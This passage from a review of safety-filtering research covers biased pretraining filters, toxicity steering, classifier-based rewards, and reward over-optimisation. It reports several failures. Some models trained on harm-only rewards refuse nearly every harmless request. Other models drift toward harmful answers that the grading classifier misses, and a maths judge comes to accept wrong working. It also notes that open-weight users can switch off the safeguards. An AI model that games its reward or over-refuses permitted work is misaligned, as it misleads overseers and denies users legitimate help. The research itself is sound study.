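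The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One reason is that some listed words are much less offensive when members of a group use them among themselves. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the program that identified dialects was trained on tweets and may have relied on the same informal words as the list. African American English made up only 0.07% of documents in the finished corpus. Restoring everything the list removed would raise that to about 0.11%, so the list made the shortage worse, but most of it had other causes.

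Lists of slurs have similar problems. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that the phrases HateBase matched most often included "slave", "married to" and "of white". Filtering with such a list could remove sentences from a history of slavery or a wedding announcement.

A classifier can take context into account only as far as its training examples teach it to. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, learned from online comments that people had rated. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) note in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that it labels some neutral text as toxic and reflects its raters' values. If most of the comments that mention a group are hostile, the classifier may learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse, as OpenAI's early classifier did with "all immigrants." A filter that scores one sentence at a time may also mistake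 a victim's account for abuse because it quotes the abuser, even if the victim condemns those words in the next sentence.

### How much text do the filters remove?

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured what filters remove from unselected web text, so their results are easier to interpret than the later audit's. They surveyed 55 technical reports to see how developers filter for harm, then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people with known gender and origin. The table shows the percentage of mentions that appear in sentences the five harm filters would remove. "Post-colonial" is the paper's term for people from formerly colonised countries and for some minorities in Western ones.

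| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

The Dolma classifier removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate of mentions of Western men, but less than 1% of either. Even the Shutterstock list, by far the harshest of the five filters, would lower women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed, so part of the gap comes from the filters working as intended. However, the method counts only people notable enough for a Wikidata entry, and only the sentence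 that triggered the filter, while C4's rule would delete the whole document.

The Dolma classifier looks biased against women here and nearly neutral in the 2026 audit, where its rates were 25.5% for women and 23.5% for men. The two results may well be compatible, because the audit covers only sentences that at least one filter flagged. If several filters flag women more often, any one filter's share of those sentences can be about the same for women and men. The audit's method can therefore hide a bias as well as exaggerate one.

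The other two filters select for quality, which they judge by how closely text resembles Wikipedia or web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They removed between 11% and 45% of mentions and affected men more than women. They were also poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia version kept 90.5% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged. For anyone worried about who appears in a training corpus, the quality filter is probably the first one to check.

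The later work supports Dodge and colleagues' findings on word lists, but it doesn't show losses of that size from toxicity classifiers set to a high threshold. The effect on a finished model is less clear. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to work worse on text by and about minorities, but they didn't train any to check, and the two later audits didn't include this test either. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Albert Xu and others, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, as evidence that this kind of filtering can make a model perform worse for the affected community.

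### Does less toxic data make a better-behaved model?

Longpre and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 made without the word list. They removed documents that scored above various Perspective thresholds, and in one case removed the least toxic documents instead. They measured how often each model produced toxic text, and fine-tuned it to recognise toxic text and answer questions. The results are percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

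| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

Filtering made the models less toxic, though Perspective was used both to filter the data and to measure toxicity, which may exaggerate the improvement. It also made the models worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6 on one set of deliberately difficult hate speech, but only from 91.2 to 89.4 on a more ordinary test of offensive language. Having less training text can't fully explain this, because removing the least toxic documents also shrank the corpus but improved recognition. A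 company that builds its guard model from its own heavily filtered language model may therefore get a worse guard model.

The C4 word list did worse than the classifier at the 0.5 threshold. It kept about as much text and damaged recognition equally, but reduced toxic output by only 25.6%.

Most people use models that have been through post-training, and in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether some toxic data in pre-training might make post-training work better. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% up to a quarter of the corpus. To suppress toxicity by steering, they then trained linear probes on the model's attention heads (parts of the network that carry information between tokens), chose the 30 heads that best separated toxic from harmless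 text, and pushed those heads' activations in the harmless direction while the model wrote.

More 4chan data generally meant more toxic output without steering, but with steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then rose again at higher shares. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model on two tests of toxic output. A higher loss on ordinary text means steering has damaged the model's general ability.

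| Training data and steering | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Weak steering worked better on the 4chan model in both tests, with almost the same loss. The advantage is less consistent with heavier steering: in the last two rows, which have similar losses, the 4chan model is better on Toxigen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

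Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text stores the concept of toxicity in directions that it also uses for unrelated things, so steering it away from toxicity disturbs those things too. In their toy model, giving a rare feature more training data made its direction more distinct. In the larger models, probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when the models were trained with 25% 4chan data.

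The benefit also appeared with direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the 10% model. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers gave only a small improvement. In a jailbreak test with 200 prompts and strong steering, 46% of attacks succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a gap that could be due to chance.

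This is a reason to test how much toxic text to remove, but it doesn't justify adding 4chan to every corpus. The best share of toxic text would probably differ in a larger model, and Li and colleagues say developers should find it by experiment. The method also relies on steering to suppress toxicity, which a user of an open-weight model could switch off. The model would then be more toxic than if the developer had filtered the data.

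Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also found in *Safety Pretraining* that the cleanest data didn't produce the safest model, though they measured compliance with harmful requests instead of toxic language. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models. After safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but can undo safety training. After this fine-tuning, the model pre-trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pre-trained only on text scored 0.

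Maini and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn to handle harmful material it has never seen. That is plausible, but a corpus restricted to score 0 is also narrower in other ways, and the difference is only five points. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), again found that training only on safe text gave the least safe base model under ordinary text generation. All five researchers had worked on *Safety Pretraining* and they used much the same data and model, so the follow-up isn't independent confirmation.

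### Why weapons knowledge is different

These results don't contradict the experiments on CBRN filtering, in which removing text reduced hazardous knowledge and made it harder to restore. Those experiments tested whether a model knew certain facts, while the toxicity experiments tested how a model behaved. A model can't recite a laboratory procedure that it never learned and can't work out. Removing insults from the corpus, however, doesn't remove the ability to produce them, because a model can put together an insult from ordinary words.

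Recognising harmful content also matters more for preventing harmful behaviour than for withholding dangerous knowledge. To discuss racism without being abusive, a model has to distinguish abuse from discussion. A model that fails to recognise a request for weapons instructions may agree to help, but if filtering has worked, it has little useful information to give. Filtering doesn't always weaken recognition, either. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered one. Developers should therefore choose filters separately for each kind of harm. A broad filter can make sense for a narrow set of dangerous facts even if it would be a mistake for toxic language.

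### Alternatives to deletion

A filter gives each document a weight of one or zero. Developers could instead reweight the corpus so that the model sees doubtful text less often. Li and colleagues tested something similar by varying the share of 4chan posts, and their best result came from an intermediate share. But they varied the amount of text from one source, while a developer would have to set weights from a classifier's scores, which would carry the classifier's biases into the weights.

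Another option is to rewrite harmful text. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents scored 1 to 3 to explain the subject and its dangers. They turned the worst documents, scored 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those conversations into moral lessons. Adding the rewritten documents to the safe text lowered compliance after the mathematics fine-tuning to 33.6%. Adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Some of this improvement may come from the refusals giving the model direct practice for the test, rather than from preserving the original text.

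Rewriting can also lose facts. One example in the paper by Maini and colleagues is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, rewritten as a conversation between a parent and a child. The excerpt they print omits the place and year, and it describes the victims hanging from trees, which the caption never mentions.

Developers can also keep harmful text and mark it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the text's length. The model learned to predict the token near harmful material. While generating an answer, the system considers several continuations and discards the half with the highest predicted probability of leading to the token. Together with the rewritten data, this reduced compliance to about 8%. When the team introduced the token only during fine-tuning,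 compliance was about 30%.

An older approach adds a toxicity score to each training text, then prompts the model with a score of zero when it is used. Li and colleagues found that this roughly halved toxicity on Toxigen but hardly changed it on RealToxicityPrompts. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage.

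The best time to introduce rewritten and marked text seems to depend on how the model will generate answers. Sam and colleagues trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training before adding the other material, and compared them with a model that saw only safe text throughout. Starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest base models with ordinary generation, but starting immediately was best with the method that discards risky continuations, presumably because the model had more practice with the warning token.

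Introducing the extra material early also seemed to help general knowledge. The model that received it from the beginning answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, against 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. But an earlier start also meant more rewritten text and refusals, so timing isn't the only difference between these models. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity can't explain the safety results, since more of this material didn't consistently make a model safer. A cleaner test would give every model the same amount and vary only when it appears.

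## How can a classifier's score be used to train a model's answers?

In post-training, a developer can apply a moderation classifier to the answers a model learns to imitate or to the answers it writes itself. The least direct method is to remove flagged examples before training. Two more direct methods are to have the model write several answers and train it on those with the best scores, or to label each text with its score so that the model learns to produce harmless text on request. The most direct method is to use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

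### Discarding flagged examples

The developer runs a classifier over every prompt and answer in the fine-tuning data, drops the pairs that score above a threshold, and trains on the rest.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) tested this with Granite Guardian, a 2-billion-parameter guard model, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Dropping the flagged examples restored much of the safety lost in unfiltered fine-tuning, and the model kept its general ability. But the guard model missed 3% of the examples in a wholly harmful dataset. The filter also accepts or rejects each example whole, so a long and mostly acceptable answer can carry an unsafe passage into training.

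Some harmless-looking examples also make a model less safe, and a classifier that judges content is unlikely to flag them. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) instead looks for examples that would change the model's parameters in much the same direction as unsafe answers do, and applies this method to Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. *DataShield* (2026) compared several filters that each removed the riskiest fifth of an ordinary instruction dataset. In one case, 60% of the attacks in a safety test succeeded against a Llama 3 model trained on the remaining examples, up from 12.75% before fine-tuning.

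The examples can also come from the model itself. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), each model answers a set of prompts once, Llama Guard 3 discards the unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest. The filter dropped only 0.16% of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's answers to harmful prompts. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, it dropped 12.9% of the answers to harmful prompts and 11.0% of those to harmless ones. Because these two rates are so close, some of the flags were probably false alarms.

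### Keeping the best of several answers

If a model rarely gives a good answer, asking it once per prompt yields little to train on, so the developer can ask for several answers, score them all with the classifier, and fine-tune the model on the ones that pass. If one answer in ten is good enough, eight independent attempts produce at least one good answer 57% of the time.

*MART* (2023) used this method late in training, varying the randomness so that the answers would differ. An answer had to pass two thresholds, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A refusal with no explanation counted as safe but not helpful enough. In the first round, when few answers passed both thresholds, the researchers put a safety instruction before each prompt to get better answers.

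The method wastes information because the model learns nothing from the rejected answers. An answer that just missed the threshold counts the same as the worst one in the batch.

### Labelling text with its score

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the bad text and labelled it. They did this during pre-training, in four steps:

1. Split each document into sentences and have Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, estimate how likely each sentence is to be toxic.
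2. Put a "good" marker in front of every sentence that passes a threshold, and a "bad" marker in front of the others.
3. Train the model in the usual way to predict the whole sequence, markers included.
4. When the finished model writes, start it off with the "good" marker.

The model therefore learns what toxic text looks like and that such text follows the other marker. Maini and colleagues apply a similar principle by inserting a warning token into harmful passages.

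Korbak and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for text from an ordinary model and 0.0011 for text from the model trained with markers. Detoxify supplied both the labels and these scores, so the true improvement may be smaller. Filtering with Detoxify also worked well against toxicity, but it lowered accuracy on a test of passage comprehension, while the markers did not.

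Models that saw markers only in the last half or tenth of training remained considerably more toxic than the model that had them throughout. The markers gave limited protection against deliberate attacks. When another language model spent ten rounds writing increasingly provocative prompts, the toxicity of the answers kept rising, though it stayed well below the ordinary model's. Anyone who can run the model directly could presumably start it with the "bad" marker.

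### Using the score as a reward

The simplest way to turn a classifier's score into a reward is

$$r = 1 - p(\text{harmful})$$

where *p*(harmful) is the classifier's estimate that the answer is harmful. If the classifier returns a score for each category, the developer can use the highest.

A reward means little on its own, because some prompts invite harmful answers more than others. A widely used method called GRPO therefore has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, who used the method to train a guard model, give the calculation in its plainest form:

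$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j$$

Here *K* is the number of answers and *A* is each answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It usually also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

Suppose someone asks how to open a neighbour's locked front door, and the model writes four answers. The last two columns show what happens if the developer replaces the score with a yes/no verdict that gives a reward of 1 whenever *p*(harmful) is below 0.5.

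| Answer | *p*(harmful) | Reward | Advantage | Yes/no reward | Yes/no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in one sentence | 0.02 | 0.98 | +0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests phoning the neighbour or a locksmith | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains in general how locks work | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Names tools and outlines a technique | 0.38 | 0.62 | −0.18 | 1 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.80, so training reinforces the first two answers and discourages the others. With the yes/no reward, every answer scores 1, which equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens if all four answers are above the threshold and score 0. This is common in practice. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found no signal in 92% of groups of eight answers with a yes/no reward, compared with 70–75% when the reward was the probability.

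The Qwen team at Alibaba used a yes/no reward in one experiment in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). To avoid wasting computation, the team had the model answer each prompt eight times before training and dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This helps at the start, but as the model becomes safer, more of the remaining prompts will get only safe answers.

The probability gives more signal, but it measures the classifier's confidence, so a difference between 0.30 and 0.38 may come from word choice rather than from how dangerous the answers are.

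### Why a harm score alone rewards refusing everything

The one-sentence refusal got the highest reward in the example, and a refusal would probably get the highest reward on a harmless prompt too. For example, a programmer might ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A correct answer that repeats the word "kill" might get a harm score of 0.04, and a refusal 0.01. The rewards would then be 0.96 and 0.99, so the model would learn to refuse.

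Even a gap of 0.03 can matter, because many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two, the better answer then gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards were. Small preferences for refusal can therefore have a large effect over thousands of training steps.

A moderation taxonomy lists only kinds of harm, so its scores can identify forbidden answers but not good ones. An excellent answer can score close to zero in every category, but so can a refusal, a blank page, a wrong answer to a sum or a paragraph on an unrelated subject. Adding categories wouldn't help, because each would describe another kind of harm. To recognise a good answer, the developer needs a separate judgement of whether it gives the user what they reasonably asked for.

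The Qwen team's experiment shows how far the problem can go. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with two different rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward started from a helpfulness score *h*, which came from a separate model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

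A refusal therefore scores at most −5, which is usually better than an unsafe answer but worse than a safe and useful one. Qwen3Guard could provide the refusal label because the team had trained it to recognise refusals as well as its harm categories.

The table gives the percentages for the model version that answers without reasoning first. The team measured safety with two reference judges, WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, to avoid relying on the classifier that had supplied the reward.

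| Training | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to the larger Qwen model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| Mixed reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, but the team reports only one refusal rate. If that rate covers the whole set, the guard-only model answered at most 75 prompts, so it refused at least 135 of the harmless ones.

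The damage barely affected the guard-only model's scores on ordinary ability tests in mathematics and science, because those tests contain nothing the model had learned to refuse. A developer who checked only safety and ability would have seen an almost perfect result.

The mixed reward clearly worked better, but the two judges' ratings of how safe it made the model differ by nearly 12 points. There is more room to disagree about an answer that helps with part of a harmful request than about a flat refusal. The model also lost some ability. In the version that reasons before answering, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

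### How large should the penalty for refusing be?

The Qwen team trained only on harmful prompts, so its penalty taught the model to respond to harmful requests without a plain refusal, perhaps by explaining the danger or offering a legal alternative. Other designers add harmless prompts and penalise refusals only on those. They must then decide how much a wrongful refusal matters compared with a harmful answer.

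*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the numbers for a deliberately lopsided reward. On a risky prompt, refusing earns 3 and answering costs 3. On a harmless prompt, refusing costs 1.5 and answering earns 1.5. Suppose a model can't tell which kind of prompt it has and the chance that it is risky is *q*. Refusing has the higher expected reward when

$$3q - 1.5(1-q) > -3q + 1.5(1-q)$$

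which simplifies to *q* > 1/3. The model does best by refusing even when the prompt is more likely to be harmless than risky. This reward also had a separate rule for prompts labelled ambiguous, where refusing earned 2 and answering only 0.5. A revised version cut the reward for refusing an ambiguous prompt to −0.2, which makes answering the better choice.

Equal weights in a combined reward don't always work. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) used a reward that combined safety and helpfulness scores with a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When the safety score and the refusal penalty had about the same weight, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers made the safety weight much larger and kept the penalty as a smaller correction.

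Dividing prompts more finely can reduce the conflict. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes harmful prompts from merely sensitive ones. The reward from Qwen3Guard for a safe answer is at most 1.5 on harmful prompts but only 0.5 on sensitive ones, where the model can earn a separate reward for complying.

All these schemes depend on sorting the prompts correctly. If a harmless prompt is labelled harmful, training rewards the model for refusing it. In a test by Huang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 recognised only 57% of harmless prompts as harmless, while WildGuard recognised 92%. The choice of classifier for sorting prompts, before any answer is scored, can therefore cause over-refusal.

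### Rules for the form of a refusal

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier OpenAI paper on the same problem, separates the content policy from a "behavior policy", which defines the right response to each kind of request. Under the behavior policy, the model should briefly apologize and refuse when asked for criminal advice. If someone expresses a wish to self-harm, it should reply with empathy and acknowledge their feelings, but still withhold any methods. If asked to classify or translate a hateful text, it should give an ordinary, helpful answer.

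The moderation classifier's main job in this system was to find and sort about 6,700 training prompts. A large language model then graded the answers by estimating the probability that simple statements about them were true, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". The total reward adds these probabilities to a helpfulness score:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i$$

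Each *φ* is the probability of one statement or a combination of statements, and each *w* is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt. For a prompt that the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. They then ran a short computation to find weights that ranked the four in the right order. The method needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

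Breaking the judgement into small statements made grading easier for a model, but the grader still had to be capable. The largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly, while the second largest judged only 74.8% correctly. Models trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests.

Mu and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning on helpfulness data alone, and with a version that added safety ratings from experienced human labellers. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

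| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Added human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Added rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with rules gave the best balance, though the model trained on human ratings was the safest. The helpfulness-only model looks fairly safe here partly because most of the 353 prompts were harmless. On 790 prompts that OpenAI's classifier had flagged in real conversations, Llama Guard 2 judged 85.7% of that model's answers safe, compared with 95.2% for the model trained with rules and 98.8% for the one trained on human ratings.

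The first model trained on human ratings had gone much further and refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its ratings data included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the scoring model learned to rate refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety ratings made up 1% of the scoring model's data. The team fixed the problem by adding a badly rated refusal to every harmless prompt. Human labels can produce the same failure as a harm classifier if they include too few examples of wrongful refusals.

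OpenAI later moved further from training models to either refuse or comply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as safe general information in place of dangerous details. A classifier that returns only the probability of harm couldn't supply this reward. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained with this reward, was safer than its earlier model o3 on dual-use prompts and considerably more helpful. The two models differ in many other respects, though OpenAI says controlled experiments pointed in the same direction.

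### Competing rewards for reasoning and answers

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) suspected that models refuse too much because their reasoning only confirms a decision already made. They wanted a model to explore the harmful reading of an ambiguous prompt before deciding how to answer. They therefore rewarded harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer, whereas the Qwen team had required safe reasoning.

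On harmful prompts, the answer's reward was 1 minus its highest category score from OpenAI's moderation service. The reasoning's reward was its own highest category score, capped at 0.3 to limit how harmful the reasoning became. On harmless prompts, which made up half the training set, the reward was the average of a helpfulness score and a language model's label for whether the answer was a refusal.

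Adding the reasoning and answer rewards together didn't work well. The model soon learned to give safe answers, and then the reasoning reward dominated training. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. The researchers then applied each reward only to its own part of the text and calculated separate advantages for reasoning and answers. This limited the harmful reasoning without making the answers less safe.

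To measure the trade-off, they combined the share of attacks the model resisted with the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts it answered. The model scored 0.930 out of 1 when trained with separate rewards, 0.910 with the added rewards, and 0.892 with an answer reward alone. Each score is for a model made by averaging the parameters of four training runs.

These gains are modest, and the combined score can be fairly high even when one of its two rates is zero. The score is the quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so a model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would score 0.71. The F1 score that Mu and colleagues used to combine safety and helpfulness would be zero for that model.

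Kim and Kumar also replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text from another model, to see whether it could recover. On one set of harmful prompts, the answers scored 0.901 for safety with separate rewards and 0.869 with the answer reward alone. The same moderation service supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so part of the advantage may come from answers that suit that classifier.

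## What happens when a model is optimised against a classifier's score?

When one classifier supplies both the reward and the test score, as in part of Kim and Kumar's experiment, a high score may mean that the model has become safer or that it has drifted towards kinds of harm the classifier overlooks. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to which has happened, because most people who write such text aren't trying to earn a good score. Reinforcement learning generates thousands of answers and reinforces whichever score best, including those the classifier got wrong.

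A small calculation shows the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning that penalises drift from the original model:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

Here *π*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, *r* is the reward, and *λ* is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a model responds to harmful prompts in three ways, and the classifier misjudges only the rarest of them. The reward is 1 minus the harm score, and *λ* is 5.

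| Kind of answer | Before training | Reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 0.98 | 97.2% |
| Harmful, and the classifier notices | 49% | 0.05 | 0.9% |
| Harmful, and the classifier overlooks it | 1% | 0.97 | 1.9% |

The model is much safer, with harmful answers down from 50% to under 3%. But harmful answers that the classifier misses have almost doubled, and it now misses two-thirds of all harmful answers instead of one in fifty. The classifier still labels about 98% of all answers correctly, so this problem would be hard to detect from its overall accuracy. The problem would be worse if the reward on these prompts also included helpfulness, because a detailed harmful answer could then receive a higher reward than a refusal.

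Some errors in a classifier's score do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. That score still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring one works as well as with a perfect score. Errors matter only when they favour bad answers that the model can produce.

### Earlier evidence of over-optimisation

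Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens when a language model trains against a reward model, which is a model that predicts people's preferences. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its judgements trained smaller reward models, and the team optimised a language model against those. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the language model wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed this curve:

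$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The distance *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write, and *α* and *β* depend on the small reward model. The large model's score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Reward models that were larger or trained on more data allowed more real improvement.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how much the amount of data matters. They found that the greatest achievable gain grows roughly with

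$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and *K* is the amount of drift the developer allows. Logarithms grow slowly, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the first limit by only about 40%. A developer with little data should therefore stop optimising sooner. This applies only loosely to moderation classifiers, which usually learn from harm labels instead of comparisons, and the experiments selected among existing answers without training the language model.

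Both studies used one model as the ground truth for assessing another. Mathematics allows a stricter test because an answer is either right or wrong. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems, with a reward based on the probability a judge model gave that each answer was correct. The judge had access to the problem and the working, but not the correct answer.

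With a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A 1-billion-parameter judge ended up accepting almost every answer, though only 2% were right. With the most accurate judge, which had 7 billion parameters, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. One solution this judge accepted from the larger of the two models is correct until the last line, which gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

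Across 12 pairings of model and judge, more accurate judges were generally harder to exploit. Wang also ran a control that rewarded only correct answers. It raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points but didn't clearly improve the smaller model's. The judges therefore don't fully explain why the smaller model failed to improve, though they probably explain why it got worse.

Toxicity has no objectively correct label, so in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings. They made a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic by filtering its training data, discarding toxic outputs and steering its activations, separately and in combination. In one combination, they removed every training document with a Perspective score above 0.05 and discarded toxic outputs. This reduced the chance that Perspective would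 flag at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt from 44% to 1%.

Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic on average. But after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were harmless in their judgement. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". As in the earlier self-harm example, most flagged texts are false alarms once real cases are rare. Pushing the score lower still may mainly discourage the model from mentioning gay people.

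The most striking result from Welbl and colleagues, who didn't use reinforcement learning, concerns false alarms. With a reward based on the probability of harm, a different concern is that the model will move towards harm the classifier misses.

### The Jev experiment

Lee and colleagues tested this with Jev, a commercial classifier that answers a fixed question, such as whether a response meaningfully helps someone cause harm, with a probability and no explanation. Jev's confidence is the probability of harm or of no harm, whichever is larger. On 100 human-labelled examples, its verdicts were at least 95% accurate when its confidence was 0.93 or higher. In a cascade, a stronger judge would check only the less confident verdicts, so a harmful response to which Jev gives a probability of harm below 0.07 would pass without a second check.

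Before any training, the researchers ran Jev on responses that people had labelled. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A model trained against Jev could therefore gain from these confident errors only by producing harmful responses that Jev passes.

The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training pool, and the rest were borderline or ordinary. Each run had 300 steps, and each step used 32 prompts with eight responses to each, for a total of 76,800 responses. The team tried six rewards:

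| Name used here | Reward on harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Probability | 1 minus Jev's probability of harm |
| Probability plus helpfulness | The same, with a helpfulness score added on the other prompts |
| Yes/no | 1 if Jev's probability of harm is below 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Probability plus second judge | GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, gives a yes/no verdict where Jev is unsure |
| Second judge only | GPT-4o mini gives a yes/no verdict on every response |
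| WildGuard | 1 minus WildGuard's probability of harm |

On borderline and ordinary prompts, every version rewarded the model for not refusing. The researchers ran each version with two random seeds, but they tried the yes/no and WildGuard rewards only on Llama.

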